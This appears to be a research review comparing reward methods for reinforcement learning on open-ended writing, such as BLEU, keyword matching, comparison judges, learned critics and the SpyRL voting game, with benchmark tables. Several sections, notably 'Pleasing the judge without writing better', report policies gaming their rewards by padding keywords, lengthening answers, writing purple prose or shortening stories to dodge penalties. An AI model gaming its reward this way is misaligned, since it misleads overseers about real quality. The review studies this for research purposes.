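Chang and colleagues found that word overlap predicts users' preferences on general requests better than expected. It would be expected to be a poor reward for writing because it can score a sentence that reverses the plot above a faithful paraphrase. They took 889 prompts on which Chatbot Arena users had chosen between two answers, and checked how often different scorers picked the same one. BLEU with five references per prompt agreed with users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the 8-billion-parameter preference model and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

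Much of BLEU's agreement with users comes from its references, which were written by strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a single reference from a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, agreement fell to 60.9%, lower than the agreement from always picking the longer answer. A BLEU reward can therefore transfer a stronger model's preferences to the model being trained. Combining BLEU with a preference model matched users' choices more often than either did alone, which suggests that they measure somewhat different things.

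Chang and colleagues trained with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing requests. They chose the prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Just under half of the references in the larger pool were human-written, and the rest came from language models. They also trained other copies of the model using a preference model, random rewards, or SFT on the references.

### Rewarding the important words

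Jiang and colleagues object that BLEU counts every word, although only some of them matter. In their method, RLVRR, a language model lists the key points in a reference answer and picks out keywords of one or two words for each. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. A program then finds them in the policy's answer and computes

content score = longest series of keywords in the same order / number of keywords in whichever text has more

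and averages this over the key points. Each prompt has three references, and each key point counts the best match among them.

Suppose someone asks what to do about a business partner who has stopped answering messages. One key point in the reference has the keywords "partnership agreement", "written notice" and "mediator", in that order.

| Answer | Keywords found | Content score |
|---|---|---|
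| Covers all three in order | 3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Leaves out the mediator | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Covers all three, then repeats them | 6 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Suggests finding out whether the partner is ill | 0 | 0 |

The formula penalizes repetition because when Jiang and colleagues rewarded the simple share of keywords present, the policy padded its answers to include more of them, and its average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. But the formula gives no credit to the suggestion about illness, which might be the best advice of the four.

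The other half of the reward covers style. A language model writes short Python programs that check features of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and gives each check a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

The two studies trained the same base models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but used different benchmarks, so only scores within a column are comparable. The "probability" row shows results for RLPR's mean-token-probability reward.

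| Average benchmark score | Chang, 3B | Chang, 7B | Jiang, 3B | Jiang, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.1 | 34.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 25.8 | 35.3 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| SFT on the references | 32.2 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| BLEU | 33.8 | 44.6 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Probability of the reference | – | – | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric judge | – | – | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Preference model | 36.2 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
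| RLVRR | – | – | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Random rewards barely helped in three of the four columns and hurt performance in the fourth. The spurious gains Qwen models make in mathematics therefore don't seem to extend to these benchmarks, and the other rewards must be teaching or eliciting something that random rewards don't.

The studies disagree about BLEU. It comes within 1.3 points of the preference model on the 7B model in Chang and colleagues' study, but trails it by 5.7 points on the one in Jiang and colleagues' study, where it also does worse than SFT. Chang and colleagues selected prompts using the method they had found worked best for BLEU, while Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random and used a newer preference model. Either difference could matter, but neither study tests which one does. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT had the highest average in Chang and colleagues' study (33.2), followed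 by BLEU (32.2) and the preference model (31.6).

### How much the reference rewards improved the writing

On the creative tasks in WildBench, a set of real user requests, a model judge gave Chang and colleagues' 7B model 66.7 after training with BLEU and 67.2 after training with the preference model. The SFT model scored 60.4. The BLEU-trained model's factual claims were also more accurate than those of the other two on two of three question sets. These results give no evidence that training to match a reference harmed creative answers more than training with the preference model did.

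The human comparison does not clearly support the study's conclusion that the BLEU-trained model and the one trained with a preference model are equally good. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models without knowing which model had written which. The first rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. The second preferred the preference-model version's answer in 57 pairs. If more than six of the other 63 were ties, that researcher preferred the preference-model version more often than the BLEU version.

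RLVRR has the highest average in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but most of its lead comes from following instructions exactly. On the 7B model, it beat the preference model by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers. Its lead was larger on IFEval (4.6 points) and FollowBench (5.6), which measure how well answers satisfy explicit constraints. RLVRR's style checks on length and formatting would likely help with such constraints. The results are therefore stronger evidence of better compliance than of better writing, and none of the five benchmarks uses human readers.

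The choice of keywords also mattered less than one might expect. With keywords picked at random, the 3B model averaged 27.0, close to the 28.8 it reached with the preference model.

Jiang and colleagues found that RLVRR outperformed SFT trained on ten times as much data, but only by 0.6 and 1.3 points. They also report that RLVRR preserves diversity, based on finding that five answers to the same prompt shared about as many phrases as answers from the preference-model version did, but that test can't detect whether five stories have the same plot in different words.

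After training on open-ended requests, with no mathematical problems, the 3B model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 49.8. A control in the same study undermines the evidence that this gain reflects transfer from open-ended to closed tasks. On the separate MATH benchmark, random rewards raised the model's score from 54.0 to 59.7, and RLVRR raised it to 60.6, so most of that improvement required no information from the references.

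Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to open-ended tasks, was limited. Training the 3B model only on mathematics with an answer checker raised its open-ended average from 9.6 to 22.6, well below the 31.1 it reached with RLVRR. Mixing the two kinds of training in equal parts gave 51.9 on mathematics, the same as training on mathematics alone, and 30.7 on open-ended tasks.

### Using the reference as an opponent

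A judge can also use a reference for comparison without treating it as the right answer. In *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares the policy's text with a reference. The policy earns 1 if its text is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. Copying the reference would earn only a tie, so this reward doesn't have the usual imitation ceiling, but it is limited by what the judge can recognize as better.

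The references come from language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and from the policy itself before training. Another judge ranks them by quality. For each prompt, the policy first competes against the weakest reference, and each time it wins, the next stronger reference replaces the one it beat. Judges tend to favor the text they read first, so the policy's text always goes second, which makes winning harder.

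Lei and colleagues trained models that had already had SFT on writing. The average score across three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 84.0 to 87.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. More SFT on the references did not really improve either model. Readers' judgments are a more important test than benchmarks, whether or not they are blinded. Annotators who compared answers to 100 requests preferred both trained models to their SFT versions, with published margins of 20% and 26%.

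One experiment indicates how little the content of the reference contributes. It used a fixed reference for each prompt and varied where the reference came from:

| What the 7B Qwen model had to beat | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Its own earlier answer | 86.80 |
| An answer from Qwen-Plus, a stronger model | 86.98 |
| An answer from DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
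| The best answer available | 82.51 |

The policy gained about 94% as much from competing against its own earlier answers as from competing against Qwen-Plus. It had written those answers itself, so it can't have learned much from their content, and most of the useful information must have come from the judge's preferences. Training against the strongest references left the policy worse than it was before training, because it rarely won and so rarely received a reward.

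Comparison seems to help the judge. A version in which the judge scored each text on its own reached only 84.50. But the comparison reward both gives the judge a reference and has it choose between two texts, so it is hard to tell how much each helps.

*R2-Write* uses the same win, tie or loss reward and adds a reward for useful revision in the chain of thought. The judge finds each passage where the policy criticizes its draft. A passage scores +1 if the problem is real, the proposed change fits the criteria and the change appears in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The average of these scores counts only when the answer wins or ties, so the policy isn't rewarded for revisions that look thoughtful but end in a bad text.

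This rule can give a losing answer a higher reward than a tied one. If the answer and the revisions count equally, a tied answer with only useless revisions earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, while an answer that loses earns 0. How often this happens depends on the weights and on how many revisions the judge rejects.

*R2-Write* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 71.8 to 80.7 on WritingBench after SFT on examples of reflection and revision. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer then raised the score to 82.2, and adding the revision reward raised it to 83.8, so most of the gain came before any reinforcement learning. The paper also gives a 7-billion-parameter Writing-RL model a score of 78.2, while Lei and colleagues report 87.2 for theirs, so WritingBench scores from different papers evidently aren't on the same scale.

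### Human stories as demonstrations

*POLARIS* combines a rubric judge with human writing in another way. Its data consists of 1,388 human-written stories with prompts that a language model reconstructed from them. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, writes five stories for each prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash scores them using a rubric. A story can earn up to 100 points in total for six strengths, such as character and voice, and lose up to 151 for ten faults, such as clichés and incoherence, so its score can fall far below zero.

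The human story joins the group as a sixth member, and the same judge scores it. Only the policy's five stories determine the group's mean and standard deviation. After a short warm-up, the human story's advantage is

0.4 × (its reward − mean) / standard deviation

If the policy's stories receive rewards of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, their mean is 0.40 and their standard deviation is about 0.07. A human story with a reward of 0.60 gets an advantage of 1.13, compared with 1.41 for the policy's best story. The update makes both stories more likely.

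This isn't a reconstruction reward, because it doesn't reward the policy's own stories for resembling the human one. Whether the policy imitates the human story also depends on the judge's score. If the human story scored only 0.35, its advantage would be −0.28, and training would make it less likely. A policy that outscored the human stories would start to move away from them. The judge's standards, rather than the human writers' ability, limit what the policy can learn.

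GPT-5.4 scored the results with the same rubric. The table also includes EQ-Bench's long-form rubric, which training did not use, and WritingBench's literature and arts requests.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Story Quality | Story Quality, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 | 6.8 |
| SFT on the same stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 | 2.7 |
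| Rubric judge alone | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 | 7.8 |
| Rubric judge and human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 | 7.9 |

The judge alone produced about 93% of the improvement in Story Quality. Human stories helped most on requests for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, two to three times as long as any story in the training data. Each version was trained only once, so the small differences between the last two rows could be luck.

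SFT failed badly, and its stories ran far over the requested length. The collection may have been too small for direct imitation, as when Gurung and Lapata fine-tuned a model on novels. That would make SFT an easy control to beat.

Two readers rated 60 pieces of writing one at a time, without knowing which model wrote each. The researchers calculated win rates from the overall ratings, counting ties as half a win. The trained model had a win rate of 67.5% against its starting version, with a 95% interval of 55% to 80%. Against a Qwen model three times as large, its win rate was 51.2%, effectively a draw.

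The gains carried over best to tasks similar to the training stories, such as fan fiction, character design and podcast scripts. The model was weaker on biography, book reviews and reflections on reading. This suggests that it learned genre conventions more than general writing skill, so rewarding quality directly doesn't guarantee broad transfer either.

### Pleasing the judge without writing better

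A judge or preference model only approximates what readers want. Early in training, higher scores usually go with better writing, because the policy has obvious faults to fix. Later, the easiest gains may come from features that the judge overrates, so scores can keep rising while the work stays the same or gets worse. Having the judge reason before scoring may catch some tricks, but training still rewards whatever the judge scores highly.

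Length is the simplest example. In Li, Chang and colleagues' comparison of scorers, a policy trained with a preference model wrote 710-word answers that human raters disliked. In Jiang and colleagues' preference-model run, answers also kept getting longer. Under RLVRR, answers grew at first, then shortened and stabilized, probably because the style checks include length.

*POLARIS* shows that a detailed rubric has the same problem. Models trained toward the rubric's strengths produced purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Stories shorter than requested also scored too high, because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find faults. To correct this, the researchers multiplied the reward by the square root of the story's length divided by the requested length, with a lower limit. A 1,000-word story keeps half its reward if the request was for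 4,000 words.

These corrections did not fully work. Readers still found the trained model's language heavy and full of jargon, and they noticed contradictory details. One story begins a scene with air that smells of "ozone, stale ramen broth, and overheated capacitors". A reader enjoyed the story's flavor but found many of its jokes forced.

The training judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also seems to rate the trained model higher than readers do. It compared finished stories in pairs on 45 prompts. On the usual chess-rating scale, its ratings imply that the trained model would beat the larger Qwen model about 68% of the time, while its win rate with readers was 51.2%. The readers saw different prompts, so this is only suggestive. The same ratings imply that the human-written stories would beat the trained model's only 56% of the time. No readers made that comparison.

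Reference-based rewards have the opposite problem, because they give too little credit to good work that takes a different approach from the reference. Adding references helps only if one of them takes the same approach as the work being scored. RLVRR gained only 0.4 points from using three references instead of one, but the same language model generated all three, so they may have been very similar.

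The reference limits how far the reward can go wrong, because the highest possible score goes to a text that is presumably good. A longer text, for example, can't outscore an exact match. A preference model has no such limit, so it might score some terrible text higher than any good one. If the policy still writes much worse than the references, this protection may be worth losing good texts that differ from them.

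### A critic trained on expert answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) proposes a method between the two. A critic reads two unlabeled answers to the same question, one from an expert and one from the policy, and tries to pick the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer instead. Both keep training, so the critic can learn to recognize tricks the policy uses to fool it.

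The policy's poem can differ completely from the expert's and still receive the full reward, as long as the critic classifies it as expert work. This largely removes the penalty for good alternatives to the expert's answer. The method also needs no human comparisons, only a collection of expert answers.

One language model acts as both the policy and the critic. The critic can declare a tie, which is useful once the answers become hard to tell apart. In one setting that worked well, the critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. A critic that can only guess would average 0.5 by choosing an answer, so it does better by declaring a tie. The policy then gets a steady 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random. The critic also practices on pairs from earlier in training so that it doesn't forget what it learned from them.

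Cai and colleagues tested this on mathematics and on poems written to a prompt, for which GPT-5 compared each poem with the expert's. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the results were:

| Training | Poems preferred to the expert's (%) | Poem score (0–100) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 54.0 | 44.2 |
| SFT on expert answers | 5.9 | 65.4 | 42.3 |
| Likelihood of the expert answer | 3.9 | 55.4 | 49.3 |
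| Critic | 25.0 | 77.3 | 57.5 |
| Answer checker | – | – | 66.2 |

The likelihood reward, a reconstruction reward in the strict sense, improved performance in mathematics but barely improved poems. This fits the earlier evidence that such rewards work on short answers and work poorly on long ones. Training with the critic worked much better with the same expert poems, so exposure to good poetry doesn't explain the difference. But no human readers judged the poems, and the critic and GPT-5 might both favor the same superficial signs of expertise.

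The mathematics results are some evidence that the critic learns more than style. When it chose among 16 attempts by the 1.5B model in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. A critic that recognized only an expert tone would probably have helped much less. But the answer checker beat it by almost 9 points on the 7B model, so a learned critic is a poor substitute when answers can be checked directly.

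The imitation ceiling remains, though it is looser. Cai and colleagues derive their method from the goal of making expert answers as likely as possible, so the ideal policy writes with the same variety as the experts and no better than they do. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's poem, even if the policy's poem is better. If the policy began to write noticeably better than the experts, the critic could learn to identify the expert's poem by its weaknesses, and the policy would lose reward for improving.

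## What this implies for training beyond mathematics and code

In that method, a program can always check whether the critic picked the expert's poem, but not whether that poem is the better one. Anyone who extends verifiable-reward training to open-ended work faces the same gap between what a program can check and what readers care about.

### Checkable rewards and valid ones

A reward is checkable if a program can compute it from a record, such as an answer key, without anyone judging quality. It is valid if work that scores higher is better. Comparing an arithmetic answer with the key gives a reward that is both. A story's word count is checkable but almost useless as a measure of quality. An experienced editor's opinion of the story is fairly valid, but no program can compute it.

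Written criteria can look more objective than they are. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests the criteria that language models write for questions the available evidence can't answer. An honest answer to such a question has to admit this. If the criteria require a specific figure and a firm conclusion, a judge could apply them without a mistake and still train the policy to make figures up.

A match with a withheld document can have the same problem. Whether it does depends on how far the context determines the answer.

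### From a proof step to a poem

Suppose that half of a policy's attempts are good and that the scorer never accepts a bad one. The scorer does reject good attempts that differ from the document, and how often this happens depends on the task. (The percentages in the middle column are invented.)

| Task | Good attempts that match the document | Chance that a rejected attempt is good |
|---|---|---|
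| A step in a proof | 100% | 0% |
| A legal conclusion from stated facts | 90% | 9% |
| A strategy memo | 10% | 47% |
| A poem | 1% | 50% |

Each attempt at a poem had a 50% chance of being good before scoring, and a rejection barely changes that estimate. Only about 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a match.

The 100% for the proof step holds only if the surrounding lines determine what comes next. If the whole proof were hidden, a policy could prove the result in a different, equally valid way.

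A legal conclusion is nearly as well determined when a clear rule applies. If a lease requires 60 days' notice and the tenant gave 40, the notice was late. Judges disagree about harder cases, though. Published rulings are also risky to train on because the judge already knew the outcome when writing the statement of facts, so a policy could learn to guess the winner from which facts the judge emphasized. Facts taken from both parties' filings would be safer.

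A strategy memo's recommendation may depend on things the memo leaves out, such as how much cash the company had or what its chief executive wanted to hear. The recommendation may also have been wrong. A later result, such as whether a new product met its sales target, would make a better hidden answer, though it also depends on luck.

*QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents, has a judge compare the policy's report with a reference report written by a language model. The judge compares them on instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, with weights that depend on the question. For a strategic analysis of a folding iPhone, insight gets the largest weight, 0.34. For a how-to guide on a stock index, comprehensiveness and instruction following matter more. This suits a memo much better than rewarding a match with the reference, but the result is again a judge's opinion.

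### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

Researchers have also tried to get a checkable signal for open-ended work without withholding a document. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts from preference pairs, each made up of a request and two answers, one already labeled as better. The policy reads the request and both answers, which are shown in random order, then reasons about them and picks one. A rule gives it a reward of 1 if its choice matches the label and 0 otherwise. As in Golden Goose, the policy chooses from options instead of writing its own answer, but here the options are whole answers.

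The researchers made about 20,000 questions from existing preference datasets and dropped those the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. When they trained only on the remaining questions, the model's answers became very short. They therefore added about 1,000 open-ended prompts, used a preference model to score the policy's answers, and gave this part of the training a weight of 0.1.

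The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which RPT also started from. One control used a preference model on about 20,000 general prompts. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without having the policy write anything.

| Benchmark | Untrained | DPO on the same pairs | Preference model | Multiple choice |
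|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.32 | 7.36 | 7.88 | 8.43 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 15.54 | 17.92 | 28.78 | 39.41 |
| WildBench | 1.98 | 2.07 | 1.57 | 3.28 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 55.60 | 58.28 | 69.52 | 75.65 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | 2.50 | 4.40 | 4.82 | 6.22 |
| IFEval | 72.58 | 73.38 | 75.37 | 76.71 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 73.10 | 72.98 | 74.35 | 75.65 |
| Average | 32.66 | 33.77 | 37.47 | 40.76 |

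Practice at judging answers seems to have helped the model write them, which would be transfer from a closed task to an open one. The weak DPO result suggests that exposure to the preference pairs isn't enough to explain the improvement. The model's answers were about as long as those from the preference-model run, so length doesn't explain it either.

Other results weaken the case. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, multiple choice led the preference model by an average of 2.30 points, but about 80% of that lead came from the two instruction-following benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answers without a long chain of thought, the lead was only 0.50 points.

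The results also depended heavily on the small set of prompts scored by the preference model. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same questions but took these thousand prompts from the preference pairs instead of the general collection, the 14B model's average fell from 40.76 to 35.60. That drop equals nearly two-thirds of the original run's gain over the untrained model. Training on the thousand general prompts alone would show how much the questions add.

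The rule checks only whether the policy picked the answer that the labeler judged better, so any bias in the labels carries into the reward. A policy that guesses will also be right half the time.

### A game in which one writer lacks information

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpyRL, a method that creates its own answer key by adapting a party game in which players try to identify a spy. Five copies of a model do the same task, such as writing a story, but one of them, the spy, gets an incomplete version of the input. The copies then read all five outputs and vote on which came from the spy. Because the program chose the spy, it can check which votes are correct.

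For example, the prompt might be: "A woman burns a letter before reading it, and ten years later the sender knocks on her door." If the program hides the part about the sender, the spy's story will probably have no visitor in it. (The paper's main text describes hiding 20% of the prompt, but the published instructions tell the players that the spy receives no prompt at all.)

The model trains alternately on voting and writing. In the voting stage, a correct vote earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In the writing stage, the rewards are

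spy's reward = −β(s − c)

another writer's reward = β(s − c)/4 − λ(v − c)

where s is the number of votes for the spy, v is the number for that writer, c is the average number for the four writers who are not the spy, and β and λ are weights. Suppose three votes go to the spy and two go to a writer who had the full prompt but wrote an unusual story. With both weights set to 1, the rewards are:

| Player | Votes | Reward |
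|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| Writer of the unusual story | 2 | −0.875 |
| Each of the other three writers | 0 | +1.125 |

The program can detect that two of the votes were wrong. Those votes would earn no reward in the voting stage, but in the writing stage they still count against the unusual story. Training returns to the voting stage only when about 40% of votes are wrong or half the voters abstain, so such mistakes can be common. The paper's pseudocode labels the writers' rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

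The voters also effectively judge quality, because their instructions list clichés, shallowness and weak structure as signs of a spy's story, along with a mismatch with the prompt. Another listed sign is that a story differs from the others, which could discourage originality. Finding the spy is a fairly valid test for summaries, where missing information is itself a serious fault, but in fiction a dull story that mentions the visitor can escape suspicion.

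### How well SpyRL worked

In an unusually large human evaluation of SpyRL's writing, ten PhD students ranked unlabeled outputs from four models on 400 prompts, half from the collection used in training and half from WritingBench. Three of the models had been trained, one with SpyRL and the other two with Absolute Zero and R-Zero, methods in which a model sets itself problems and solves them.

| SpyRL's 4B Qwen model against | GPT-4o, training collection (%) | GPT-4o, WritingBench (%) | Readers, training collection (%) | Readers, WritingBench (%) |
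|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.3 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| R-Zero | 78.9 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 75.6 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 72.0 |

With 200 prompts per column, the readers preferred SpyRL to the untrained model by far too much for chance to explain. However, R-Zero and Absolute Zero are weak baselines, because both depend on answers that a program can check and neither improved the model's writing much.

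Models trained with rubric judges provide a harder comparison. SpyRL's stories won 59.3% and 56.2% of comparisons on the two sets of prompts against a model trained with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and 48.9% and 48.2% against one trained with GPT-4o. SpyRL therefore roughly matched training with GPT-4o, a much stronger judge, and avoided about $900 in judging costs. But the rubric runs had 50 training iterations, half as many as SpyRL's standard run, and no human readers took part in this comparison.

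Wang and colleagues also tested each trained model on tasks outside its training. GPT-4o rated the summary-trained model's stories above the untrained model's in 59.1% of comparisons. The story-trained model's summaries won 51.8% to 56.1% of the time, barely an improvement, since the untrained model scored about 52% against itself under the same procedure.

Training on mathematics made the writing worse. The mathematics-trained model's average on seven exam benchmarks rose from 41.4 to 50.4, but its stories won only 40.9% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The training method was the same, so this is further evidence that higher exam scores don't show that a model writes better.

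It is unclear how much the known answer contributes. The 4B model scored 68.2% on MATH-500 before training, 71.6% after training without a spy, and 79.5% after training with one. This suggests the spy matters, but the test covered only mathematics. For stories, voting for the worst of five might work just as well.

### Reconstruction before other training

If labels and votes still depend on somebody's judgment, training could use withheld documents alongside them. Reconstruction could, for example, be a stage before other reinforcement learning. The imitation ceiling matters least in that role, because a later reward can favor writing that departs from the documents.

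In mathematics, RLPT followed by verifiable-reward training did better than either alone, though RLP's lead shrank after later training. To test whether reconstruction also helps as a first stage for open-ended work, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same total compute. One would train on reconstruction and then with a quality judge, and the other would train only with the judge. The reconstruction stage would be justified only if readers preferred the first copy's work after all training had finished, on tasks unlike the documents it reconstructed and across several training runs.

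### Reconstruction as the main reward

Reconstruction could also be the main reward in domains where the context or a later event determines the answer. Short legal conclusions and forecasts are better candidates than memos or poems.

An audit of the answers the reward rejects would provide the evidence needed here. For legal conclusions, lawyers could grade 200 rejected answers without seeing the real ruling. Finding about 18 sound answers would match the 9% in the earlier example, while finding 90 would mean the reward rejects good answers almost as often as bad ones.

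Researchers would have to repeat the audit as the policy improves, because the reward can become much less valid even if the scorer and the documents stay the same. Suppose the share of good answers rises from 50% to 90%, and 90% of good answers still match. Of every 100 answers, the scorer now rejects 9 good ones and all 10 bad ones, so the chance that a rejected answer is good rises from 9% to 47%.

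### Reconstruction beside a quality judge

A real document could instead help a quality judge. A policy trained against a fixed judge learns to exploit it, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also argues, and the document might make that harder.

Simply adding a match reward to the judge's score brings the imitation problem back. Suppose a judge gives the story with the letter in the piano 0.9 and a competent version of the published scene 0.7, and their match rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. The piano story scores higher overall only if the match reward has less than one-sixth of the weight.

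*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the document to write the grading criteria. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a document, such as a book abstract or a medical article, and writes a request and a reference answer based on it. It then writes up to 32 answers without the document. With the document in view again, it writes up to five criteria and uses them to grade the answers. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

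| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench, 500 questions | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.82 | 40.35 | 50.08 |
| Continued pretraining on the documents | 53.91 | 39.31 | 47.34 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 58.25 | 39.38 | 45.87 |
| Criteria based on the documents | 62.64 | 41.12 | 53.78 |

Only the document-based criteria improved all three scores, so exposure to the documents can't explain the gains. But the gains are small, and the one in creative writing is less than twice its standard error. GPT-4.1-mini judged all three benchmarks, so we don't know whether human readers would notice a difference. In *POLARIS*, human stories also added only a little to what a rubric judge achieved alone.

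To show that the document plays this role, researchers would have to compare training runs that use the same judge but give it the right document, an unrelated document of the same kind, or no document. Huang and colleagues intend the document to reduce exploitation of the judge, so the runs should continue until the policy trained without a document begins to exploit the judge. If readers then still preferred the work from the run with the right document, the document would be adding something the judge couldn't provide alone.

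### What laboratories have disclosed

A limited search of technical reports from 2026 found none in which a laboratory says it uses withheld documents to reward open-ended work when training a released model. This is weak evidence about what laboratories do, since they don't have to publish their rewards. Researchers at Microsoft, Tencent and NVIDIA have published reconstruction methods, but publishing a method doesn't show that a company uses it in its products.

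*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training process that could include such a reward. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for different domains with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combines more than ten of them into one model. The combined model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist at each token. The report presents this as a way to avoid the performance loss that often comes from mixing several kinds of reinforcement learning.

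A laboratory could therefore use reconstruction rewards to train a legal or forecasting specialist without using them for fiction. But the combined model would learn each specialist's weaknesses along with its strengths. If the fiction specialist had learned to give every story the same popular ending, the combined model would learn to do so too.
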